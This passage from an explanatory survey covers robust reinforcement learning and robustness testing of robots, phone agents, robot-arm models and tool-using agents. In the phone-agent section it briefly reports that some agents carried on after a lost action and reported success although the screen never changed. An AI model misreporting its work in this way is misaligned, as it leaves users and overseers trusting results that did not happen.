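RARL's caution improved the worst case but again lowered average performance, which was well below that of training with no adversary. RARL also did worse than ordinary TD3 on three of the five bodies. The agent whose adversary altered its actions did worse than ordinary TD3 both on average and in the worst case, probably because learning to cope with altered actions does little to prepare an agent for changes in mass or friction.

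The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. When a humanoid had to stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.00, with a spread of 3.32 between runs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) also describes this benchmark and Robust-Gymnasium as new and not yet widely adopted.

One way to tame an adversary is to give it a budget. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, keep a set of simulators with different physical properties and train more often in those where the agent does badly. Simulator k gets a weight proportional to

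ρ(k) e^(−λh(k)),

where ρ(k) is its original weight, h(k) is the agent's expected return there, and λ sets how strongly training favours hard cases. Say the agent expects 10 points on a dry floor, 8 on a wet one and 2 on ice, and all three start with equal weights. With λ = 0.25, training takes place on ice 74% of the time, on the wet floor 16% and on the dry floor 10%. With λ = 0 the weights stay equal, and with a very large λ only ice is left. The budget limits how far the weights can move from the original ones, and the algorithm finds the λ that uses it up. A second part of the method applies the worst-case formula for Kullback-Leibler balls within each trial.

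Adversarial training suits tasks where rare, harmful disturbances matter more than average ones and the adversary can produce the kinds of disturbance the robot will meet. If the adversary can also produce impossible conditions, the agent may spend most of its training on them.

### Drawing configurations at random

*Domain randomisation* is simpler. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to prepare a policy for a real robot. The designers choose a distribution over configurations. At the start of each trial, the simulator draws a configuration from it, such as a friction of 0.4 with a load of 11 kg, and the agent learns from the result as usual. Over many trials, this maximises the average return over the distribution.

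The distribution therefore matters as much as the range. In the two-route example, suppose slip probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.30. If training samples them evenly from the whole interval, the average is 0.175, the fast route is worth 4.75, and the agent learns to take the slow route. If training uses 0.05 in 80% of trials and 0.30 in the rest, the average is 0.10, the fast route is worth 7, and the agent learns to take the fast route. Someone who knows only the limits of the training range can't tell which policy the agent learned.

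An average can also hide rare failures, so *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes using an average as suitable when the designers can check that it carries over to real use.

The width of the range is also a compromise. A narrow range may not cover the real robot, and a very broad one can make policies overly cautious or, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), unstable. Cha and colleagues call for both a well-chosen range and a starting simulator that resembles the real robot as closely as possible.

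Widening the range can't help with effects that the simulator leaves out. Cha and colleagues show from the equations of motion that changing a parameter such as mass or friction has the same effect on the robot as adding a state-dependent torque to its joints. But the simulator's formulas limit which torques these changes can reproduce. If its motor model has no hysteresis, for example, no choice of parameters will produce hysteresis.

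So they add the torque directly. At the start of each trial, they give a small neural network random weights. The network reads the robot's state at every step and outputs a limited extra torque for each joint. Each trial then has its own consistent but unfamiliar physics, and the policy has to walk in every one. This seems well suited to the rubber sole, which deforms in a way nobody can quantify. The policies transferred without further training to TOCABI, a real humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing 100 kg, and they handled large differences between simulator and robot better than policies from existing methods did.

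Real-world tests can also show which factor is missing from training. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes humanoid walking behaviours that caused no trouble in simulation, but on real ground the robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unusual angle, because the ankle didn't give. The developers added rough terrain to the simulator from halfway through training, so that the policy could first learn the intended walking style on flat ground.

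Domain randomisation is a sensible first choice when the simulator can vary the important factors and the designers know roughly how common each configuration is. It needs no opponent, and in the comparison by Zouitine and colleagues it had the best average by a clear margin. However, it doesn't optimise for the worst case, so each hard configuration still needs its own test.

### Choosing configurations by regret

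Random drawing spends much of its time on configurations that the agent already handles or that no agent could handle. A curriculum can concentrate on the rest by favouring configurations with high regret. The method by Dennis and colleagues, known as PAIRED, has three learners:

1. A generator proposes a configuration.
2. The agent and a second agent both attempt the task there.
3. The second agent's return minus the first agent's serves as an estimate of regret.
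4. The generator learns to raise this estimate, while the first agent learns to raise its own return and so lowers it.

If the generator fills the lobby with ice that nobody can cross, both agents score 0 and the generator gains nothing. It also gains nothing from an easy floor. It does best with configurations that the second agent can solve and the first can't yet, and these get harder as the first agent improves.

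Samvelyan tested agents in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small worlds from the dungeon game NetHack. In one task, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door in a layout that changes every time. Three standard learning methods solved this in a small room, but none solved it in a large one. The agents hardly ever reached a reward in the large room, so they had little to learn from. Unfamiliarity wasn't the cause, since they had trained on the full distribution of layouts.

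Samvelyan also let a PAIRED generator place walls, lava, a monster and a locked door in a room of five by five squares. The agent trained only in this room, but its performance improved on much larger maps that combined locked doors, monsters and lava. Standard agents that trained directly on such a map made no progress. The curriculum seems to have helped because it started with problems the agent could sometimes solve.

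When other agents are present, a configuration may be hard only against a particular opponent. In Samvelyan's example, an empty room is hardest against an opponent who attacks head-on, while winding corridors are hardest against a defensive one. His method, MAESTRO, therefore picks rooms and opponents together. It keeps a population of opponents, stores the high-regret rooms found for each, and trains the agent on the pairs with the highest regret. If training reaches an equilibrium and both players can see everything, no opponent can exploit the agent's policy in any room.

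In practice, training may stop well short of an equilibrium, so the experiments matter more. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO on a laser tag game, with ten repetitions, and a top-down car race, with five. MAESTRO's agents trained only on random levels, then beat agents trained with several other curricula on levels designed by people, including Formula 1 tracks. On average across four laser tag levels and three tracks, they also outperformed specialists trained directly on the test levels.

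A regret-based curriculum is worth the effort when the range is large and contains many trivial or impossible configurations. It relies on an estimate of regret, but Rutherford and colleagues found that common estimates mostly track success instead. The generator can also only build configurations from the pieces it has, so the robot won't learn about ramps if the generator can't place them.

### Policies that infer the configuration

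All the methods so far can produce a policy that treats every floor alike. A policy with memory can test the floor and adjust.

Suppose that half of all floors have a slip probability of 0.05 and half of 0.30, and that the robot can take ten harmless test steps with the same slip probability as the fast route. The fast route is better if the probability that the floor is a 0.05 floor is above two thirds. That probability is 95% after no slips, 72% after one slip, and 24% after two. So the robot should go fast if it slips at most once in the test and slowly otherwise.

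| Policy | Good floor | Bad floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 8.5 | 1.0 | 4.75 |
| Always slow | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 |
| Test the floor first | 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.77 |

On a good floor, memory lets the robot avoid most of the performance loss that caution would cause. It doesn't improve the worst case, because the robot sometimes misjudges the floor from ten steps. Someone who cares only about the worst case would still choose the slow route.

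Walking robots usually learn this skill from a *teacher*:

1. In simulation, the teacher policy receives facts that a real robot can't measure, such as the friction of the floor and the weight of the load. A network compresses them into a short list of numbers, z.
2. The teacher learns to walk in randomised configurations, using z.
3. A *student* network learns to produce the same z from the last few moments of joint angles, movements and actions.
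4. The real robot uses only the student. When the load changes, its recent movements change, and so does z.

Dai and colleagues compared a version of this approach called *rapid motor adaptation* with several other approaches on a simulated two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. They tested the robot with a 15 kg load and, separately, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow training range, with loads up to 3 kg and friction coefficients down to 0.4, included neither condition, while the wide range, with loads up to 20 kg and coefficients down to 0.05, included both. Each policy received 100 ten-second speed commands, and the success rates are averages over three training runs.

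| Policy | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation with memory | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator fitted to measurements | 96% | 0% |
| Policy adapted to the condition | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation remained stable but failed because it walked on its knees, and Dai and colleagues required upright walking. A policy with memory, trained over the same range, usually walked properly. Its results still varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points under the heavy load.

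Fitting the simulator to measurements worked for the load but not for the floor, where the procedure estimated a friction of 0.89 instead of 0.25. The policy in the last row avoids such estimates. Dai and colleagues run 20 different policies in the new condition for about 30 minutes in total, use the data to adjust a learned model of the robot's movements, and then continue training inside that model. The data must come from varied policies, because a model trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that in fact collapsed at once.

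On the real robot, the adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on an oiled sheet, while the narrow policy failed all five in each condition. Dai and colleagues didn't run the wide policy or the one with memory on the real robot, so the comparison that matters most for a single robust policy was made only in simulation.

Memory is worth adding whenever the agent's observations contain evidence of the configuration before a mistake does serious harm. It fails if the first mistake ends the trial, as in the two identical lobbies. Dai and colleagues also argue that it works poorly under severe disturbances, where the agent can no longer tell from recent history what has changed.

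### What Robust-Gymnasium adds

Gu and colleagues used their benchmark to test ten algorithms, from standard ones to those for robust, safe and multi-agent learning. The experiments don't show whether robust algorithms beat standard ones, because the two groups faced different disturbances on different tasks.

The standard algorithms PPO and SAC controlled a simulated running robot while random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, altered its observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the noise appeared only after training. This supports the idea behind all the methods above, training the agent under disturbance.

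The robust algorithms were tested in changing environments. OMPO did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length, than under stable conditions. Three others were tested on opening a door or lifting an object in scenes where two features varied together, such as the distance to the door and the height of its handle. RSC, which generates altered training data as it learns, kept a steadier reward than ATLA, which trains against a learned adversary, and DBC, which learns to ignore irrelevant details. But the extra data made RSC's training less efficient.

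The multi-agent result matters for a busy lobby. It shows that training with a disturbance doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to handle it. Two algorithms each trained a pair of agents to control different joints of one running robot. Both algorithms performed worse when noise affected the agents' observations, actions or rewards, even though the noise was present throughout training.

### Does wide training make agents mediocre?

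A common objection is that an agent trained for every configuration won't be good in any of them. The best evidence for this is the robot on its knees, whose crouch is tolerable for every load and floor but poorly suited to each one.

The cause can be the same as in the two identical lobbies. Without memory, a policy has to treat look-alike configurations the same way, even when they need different actions, and a wider range tends to contain more such configurations. A larger network can't help with this because the policy would still lack the information to tell them apart.

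Kim and Sreenath measured how much accuracy is lost by training over a wide range, using a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. Inside the training range, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. Outside it, they used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 metre cable, with random pushes up to twice as strong. The table gives the average distance between the load and its intended path, for flights without a crash.

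| Training | Error inside the range | Error outside | Crashes outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Worst few percent (EPOpt) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Domain randomisation reduced accuracy by 0.3 cm inside the range and prevented most of the crashes outside it. EPOpt, which trains on the worst few percent of trials, reduced accuracy by 1.6 cm. The objection is therefore right about some methods but largely wrong about others. The crash rates are rough because Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 flights. Even if none of the 20 flights crashed, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

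Evidence is mixed on whether larger policies avoid the compromise, though defenders of wide training often argue that larger or adaptive policies do. Samvelyan trained networks of three sizes on five MiniHack tasks. The small network did better than the others on one task but poorly on two, which suggests that a network can be too small for a varied task. The medium and large networks performed equally well on all five, so beyond some point extra size made no difference there.

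The evidence for adaptive policies is stronger. Under the heavy load, Dai and colleagues' policy with memory had a speed error of 0.44 metres per second and used about 50% more power than the policy adapted to that load, which had an error of 0.24. On the slippery floor the errors were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.27. Memory therefore removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy on the slippery floor but left much of it under the heavy load.

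Variety in training sometimes improves performance. MAESTRO's agents beat specialists on the levels those specialists had trained on. PCRPO, one of the safe-learning algorithms that Gu and colleagues tested, scored higher when trained with noise than without it. An agent trained in a single configuration can settle on a poor strategy, and variety may help it find a better one.

Designers can check whether training for a wide range has made their robot mediocre in common configurations. They pick a few of these, train a specialist for each in the simulator with the same amount of computation, and compare it with the general policy. If the delivery robot succeeds in 97% of trials on a dry floor and the dry-floor specialist in 99%, the general policy loses two percentage points there, which may be acceptable for a robot that also copes with wet floors. If the gap is 20 points, the designers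 can first try adding memory, and then narrowing the range.

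## Testing the agent under changed conditions

Training an agent across a whole range of conditions doesn't guarantee that it will succeed across that range. The policy that walked on its knees had trained with heavier loads and slipperier floors than the ones it failed on. Designers therefore have to test the finished agent, and they learn the most from tests in which they know exactly what they changed.

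### A clean baseline and one change at a time

The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent under normal conditions, often called *clean*, and record its success rate.
2. Change one factor, keep the others as they were, and run the same tasks again.
3. Do this for every setting of every factor.
4. Change several factors together.

If one of each factor's five settings serves as the baseline, the delivery robot needs 28 single-factor tests. These tests show which factor causes a drop in performance, which is hard to tell when everything varies at once. But even counting the baseline, they cover only 29 of the 65,625 configurations, so the fourth step matters too.

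The task and the success check have to stay the same across conditions. If the testers allow four minutes instead of three when the lobby is crowded, the robot may appear to cope with crowds only because the test got easier. The same testers should also measure the baseline, using the same software. Otherwise, the measured drop in performance will include the effects of other differences between the two laboratories.

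Running the baseline more than once helps testers distinguish the effect of a change from random variation. Suppose an agent completes each task with probability 0.7, whatever the conditions. Of the tasks it completes in one clean run, it will fail about 30% in the next clean run. Testers who run each task once clean and once changed could easily blame the change for these failures.

### Phones with pop-ups, altered screens and lost taps

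Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to phone agents in AndroidReality, which appeared in August 2026. They started from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on an emulated phone, such as recording an audio clip and saving it. A program checks the result of each task. Between the phone and the agent they inserted a layer of software that can produce 24 types of perturbation, in three classes:

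- *Changes to the screen*, such as larger text, dark mode, a compressed display or a rotated one. They usually last for the whole task.
- *Interruptions*, such as advertisements, permission requests, notifications and update prompts. They appear at a chosen step.
- *Faults in execution*. For example, the layer drops each action with a probability of 8%, delays actions, freezes the screen or sends the phone back to its home screen.

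Each task has one perturbation, which is the same for all eight agents, and each agent attempts the task once. With or without a perturbation, an agent can take at most 20 times as many steps as a person needs. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the six agents from the GUI-Owl family. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Agent | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
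|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8 | 48.3 | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7 | 41.8 | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7 | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1 | 29.7 | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9 | 37.1 | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7 | 43.1 | 24.6 |

Liu and colleagues report drops of 13 to 36 percentage points across all eight agents, but the range for these six, 13 to 25, is more reliable. The 36-point drop is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose clean score apparently comes from its developers' own paper, so part of the drop may reflect a different test setup. The eighth agent, UI-TARS-7B-SFT, falls below the reported range because it lost less than 13 points in every class.

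The study can't show whether reinforcement learning helps, because Liu and colleagues don't say which of the eight agents were trained with it. Some were instead trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example actions.

Changes to the screen caused the largest and most uniform drops in performance. An agent taps by naming a point on the screen, and it has learned where buttons usually are. When a rotated or compressed display moves a button, the tap misses and nothing happens. The agent then often taps the same point again, in extreme cases dozens of times, until it runs out of steps.

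How long a change lasts probably adds to its effect, since a rotated screen affects every tap but the agent can dismiss an advertisement with one. The ranking also doesn't hold for every agent. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 13.6 points to changes to the screen, 19.6 to faults in execution and 26.1 to interruptions.

The habit of repeating a tap, which is harmful on a rotated screen, helps when the software drops an action. If 8% of actions get lost, the chance of losing both a tap and its repeat is only 0.64%. The agent may therefore reach its goal without recognising that something went wrong, and this failure won't show in its success rate.

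Repeating an action works only if the agent has steps left and the repetition does no harm. If the phone executes a tap on a payment button late instead of dropping it, a second tap could pay twice. Some agents also continued as if a lost action had worked, and reported success even though the screen had never changed. Testers can detect more of these problems by counting steps as well as successes, as Liu and colleagues do.

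Interruptions affected the agents very unevenly. In one trial, a security pop-up appeared while GUI-Owl-32B was supposed to record an audio clip. The agent opened the security settings, got stuck there and never made the recording, although it had completed the same task when no pop-up appeared. Other agents closed a pop-up correctly but then resumed at the wrong point or stopped early. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents losing track of the goal. This is plausible, but each condition was run only once, so some of the failures could be ordinary variation.

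The results for single perturbation types are even less precise. Message notifications reduced the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl agents from 73% to 13%. This would make notifications the most harmful perturbation, but the agents' individual scores differ in steps of 20 points, which suggests that only five tasks included notifications.

### Robot arms with a moved camera or a different starting pose

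*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for robot arms. It tested *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time.

The researchers changed seven factors: the position of the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of the objects. They generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most models solved, balanced the rest and kept 10,030.

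The table shows success rates, in percent, for five of the ten models on the variants before this selection.

| Model | Clean | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
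| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Several models fell from about 95% to under 30% when the camera moved, and π0 fell to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

RIPT-VLA is the only one of the ten models trained with reinforcement learning. The others learned from demonstrations. RIPT-VLA began as OpenVLA-OFT, so the first two rows come close to a controlled comparison. RIPT-VLA's developers let the model attempt each task several times, rewarded only success, and skipped situations where the attempts all succeeded or all failed.

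This made almost no difference to robustness. The two models differ by at most 2.9 points in any column, and RIPT-VLA is slightly worse in six of the seven changed conditions. This is probably because rewarding success under normal conditions does not teach the model to handle a moved camera. RIPT-VLA was not trained over a wide range of configurations, so the result provides little evidence about how such training would affect robustness.

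Having a wrist camera explains much of the difference between models. The test moved only the external camera, so a model that also receives images from the wrist still has one familiar view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes falls from 59.7% to 16.8%. In a more extreme test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

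When the layout changed, several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse if the target object had moved. They may have learned to reach for a particular location rather than for the object.

How the changes rank in such a table depends partly on how large the testers made each one. The camera could move up to twice as far away or rotate around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and there is no common unit for comparing those changes with a dimmer lamp. The finding that camera changes hurt most therefore applies only to the camera changes tested.

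### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also measured whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. This takes four success rates: s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ with one change each, and s₁₁ with both. Let S be their sum. Dividing each rate by S gives that condition's share of all successes, and the measure is the covariance of the two changes among the successes:

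Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

Multiplying this out gives (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S². So Δ is zero when

s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀,

and negative when s₁₁ is lower than that. Two changes count as independent if each one preserves the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present.

The researchers tested all 15 pairs of six factors on OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out wording because they suspected that those scores were deceptive. With a clean success rate of 97.1%, the formula gives these predictions for four of the pairs:

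| Pair | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and background | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Background and noise | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Camera and starting pose | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| Light and starting pose | 33.1% | 29.7% |

All 15 pairs did worse than predicted. The difference was statistically significant for 12 of them, and the other three all involve light.

A new background alone preserved 88% of the clean successes, so a tester who changed nothing else might have dismissed it as harmless. When the camera had already been moved, a new background preserved only 66% of the remaining successes.

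The result depends on the definition of independence. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by about 40 points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 58. If independent losses add, the predicted rate with both changes is slightly below zero, and the measured 19% looks better than expected. Multiplying the fractions of the original success rate that remain after each change is more sensible because it can't predict a negative rate, but a report should say which rule it used.

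Testing the delivery robot by changing one factor at a time will probably overestimate its success rate when several factors change together. Suppose it completes 90% of deliveries with only a heavy load, 90% with only a wet floor, and nearly all with neither. If the two effects were independent, it would complete about 81% with both. The true rate could be 60%, and only a test with both conditions would reveal it. A few dozen configurations can include every permitted pair of settings, which makes them useful for finding bad combinations. But each configuration changes many factors at once, so measuring the interaction between two factors then requires separate success rates for neither, each alone, and both.

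### Newer models, and models trained on the perturbations

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a lot since 2025. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that a version of the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 8,027 of the 10,030 variants, or 80.0%. In the same month, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8%, and *E0.5* (2026), from a team at X-Era AI Lab, reported 88.8%. All three models learned from demonstrations, so these gains don't show what reinforcement learning can add.

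The table compares some of these models with older ones on the final set of variants. One row shows a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks at once. The row below shows the same model after Fei and colleagues trained it further on perturbations like those in the test.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
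| RIPT-VLA | 55.2 | 31.2 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all task groups | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| The same, trained on perturbations | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| E0.5 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 88.8 |

For the further training, the researchers replayed the movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and kept more than 20,000 runs that still succeeded. They avoided copying the test exactly, for instance by using camera angles that differed from those in the test by five degrees.

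The camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which is useful if cameras on real robots move in the same way. But a test five degrees from the training angles measures interpolation, so the new score no longer shows how well the model performs under a kind of change absent from its training.

Results for different starting poses better indicate how the agent handles unfamiliar changes. The training data didn't include them, perhaps because replayed movements rarely succeed from a different pose. The score for this factor rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Testers can deliberately keep such a measure by leaving one factor out of training and reporting its score separately.

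Overall scores hide this difference. The model trained on perturbations and ABot-M0 have almost the same total, but ABot-M0, which had no such training, scores twice as high when the starting pose changes and much lower when the camera moves. The total also depends on how many variants of each factor the benchmark includes, not on how often cameras or poses change in use.

Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. *ΔWAM* lists two overall scores for π0, 53.6% from earlier work and 69.4% from a rerun. Under camera changes, π0 scored 13.8% in the earlier work and 61.0% in the rerun. A gap that large suggests that something in the setup matters as much as the model does.

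A high score on one set of perturbations may not carry over to another. The E0.5 model scored 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus but 55.4% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the same tasks in different ways. Changed positions were among the hardest LIBERO-PRO perturbations, and the model scored 23.1% on them.

The X-Era team also tested E0.5 on two real robots with unfamiliar objects and arrangements. Success fell from 100% to 73% on one and from 87% to 67% on the other, with 30 trials per condition. Part of this drop may come from a change in one of the three tasks, which required the robots to throw away every piece of rubbish. The easy version had three or four pieces and the hard one had six. A robot that handles each piece correctly 95% of the time would clear three pieces in 86% of trials and six in 74%, even if the objects were equally familiar.

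### Failed tools, renamed fields and casual wording

Agents that browse the web and call software tools face different changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them.

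Three of the study's measures concern robustness:

- *Fault robustness*: calls to tools time out, return errors or deliver incomplete data.
- *Environment robustness*: the data keep their meaning but change their form. A field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", or 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- *Prompt robustness*: the user makes the same request in other words, often with typing errors and abbreviations.

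Each score is the accuracy under the change divided by the clean accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(changed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and environment changes on τ-bench, and still high on GAIA. Prompt robustness varied much more. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

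They found it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than new wording. The way they injected faults may explain part of this. A fault affects 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software then retries the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no faults in about four out of five tasks.

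Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one of its rewordings asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent a step. A language model wrote the rewordings, and this example suggests that someone should check whether they are as hard as the originals.

Rabanser and colleagues don't report how the companies trained each model. Such models usually learn first by imitating text and then by reinforcement learning, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others. Overall reliability, which covers robustness, consistency and the ability to predict one's own failures, improved only slightly across the models in two years. Robustness on GAIA was one of the exceptions. The study doesn't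 cover models released after May 2026.

### How a good score can mislead

A model may handle reworded instructions well because it ignores them. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 25 points, a smaller drop than for any other factor except the background. Fei and colleagues suspected that some models weren't using the instruction at all, so they removed it. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one.

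A further test changed the goal in the instruction. In a scene where the model had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, the new instruction was to pick up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the models usually kept picking up the original object. Rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it, so robustness to rewording does not show that a model follows instructions. This weakness may persist in newer models, since E0.5 scored 94% on LIBERO-PRO's semantic changes but only 22% when the task changed.

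A small drop can also mean that there was little to lose, as with the phone agent that lost only 2.3 points to interruptions. The table compares it with a larger model from the same family on the tasks with interruptions:

| Agent | Clean | Interrupted | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 2.3 points | 0.93 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 61.4% | 35.2% | 26.1 points | 0.57 |

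The smaller model looks far more robust by either measure, but the larger one completed more of the interrupted tasks, so it is the better choice of the two for a phone with many pop-ups.

Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under changed conditions by clean accuracy to separate robustness from ability. This ratio can help diagnose a problem, but it gives high scores both to an agent that ignores its instructions and to one that usually fails anyway. Capping the ratio at 1 adds a smaller distortion. If a change has no real effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it, but the cap removes only the excess above 1, which biases the score downward.

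These measures can even miss an improvement. Liu and colleagues added a check before each of GUI-Owl-7B's actions to determine whether the agent is stuck, whether its last action worked, whether something is blocking the screen and whether it is still on the right task. Failures under perturbation fell from 60 to 50 out of 116 tasks, but failures without perturbation also fell, from 44 to 35. The drop in completed tasks under perturbation therefore shrank only from 16 to 15, and a report that gave only this drop would have shown almost no progress.

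A robustness claim requires the agent's success rate under each change, because the claim's criterion applies to that rate. The success rate under unchanged conditions should also be reported, to show how much of the failure the change caused.

Tests that reword an instruction also need a version in which the correct behaviour changes. A robot that always walks to the front desk would pass every rewording of "take this to the front desk", but it would fail if the testers left the lobby as it is and said "take this to the café".

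## Searching for failures and proving their absence

The tests with moved cameras and pop-ups applied changes chosen in advance, so they can miss failures in configurations that nobody thought to test. Suppose the delivery robot falls only when it carries a 15 kg load, the friction coefficient is 0.5, the motors deliver 80% of the requested torque, and eight people are crossing the lobby. This combination occurs in 125 of the 65,625 configurations, or 0.19%. Three hundred trials in randomly drawn configurations would have a 56% chance of missing all 125. The robot's average success rate is 99.8%, but its success rate in these 125 configurations is zero, and the claim requires 99% in the worst configuration.

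About 1,570 random trials would find this failure with 95% probability, and that many are easy to run in a simulator. Failures that need a particular sequence of events are much harder to find. If ten events have to happen in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, the failure turns up on average once in ten billion runs.

Testers can check an agent more thoroughly by varying the factors they suspect cause failures, using an algorithm to search for failures, or proving that a failure can't happen.

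### Moving a suspected cause

An agent can succeed by following the wrong cue, and random tests won't reveal this if the wrong cue always occurs with the right one. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind paper, gives an example in which an agent walks up a T-shaped maze and has to turn towards a pill at one end. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor was always grass when the pill was on one side and sand when it was on the other. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

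Both agents succeed about 99% of the time in mazes where the pill's position still matches the floor. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor and estimated each agent's behaviour from 1,000 runs.

| Probability that the agent turns to the pill | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, matching floor | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill on the right, matching floor | 0.987 | 0.996 |
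| Pill moved to the left, either floor | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill moved to the right, either floor | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A had learned to follow the floor. When the researchers changed the floor instead, A's choice changed with it almost every time. B went left and right about equally often because the pill was on each side equally often.

The calculation behind the last two rows shows why the ordinary test missed this. The success rate with the pill on the left is an average over the floors f:

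P(left | pill moved left) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) × P(f)

Agent A nearly always succeeds on the matching floor and nearly always fails on the other, so its average success rate is about 0.5. The ordinary test counts only the matching floor.

Moving the pill shows that A doesn't follow it, but not what A follows instead. The researchers suspected that A was following the floor and could test this. In a real lobby, the robot might be heading for the desk, a lamp above it or the sound of a coffee machine, and each possibility needs its own test.

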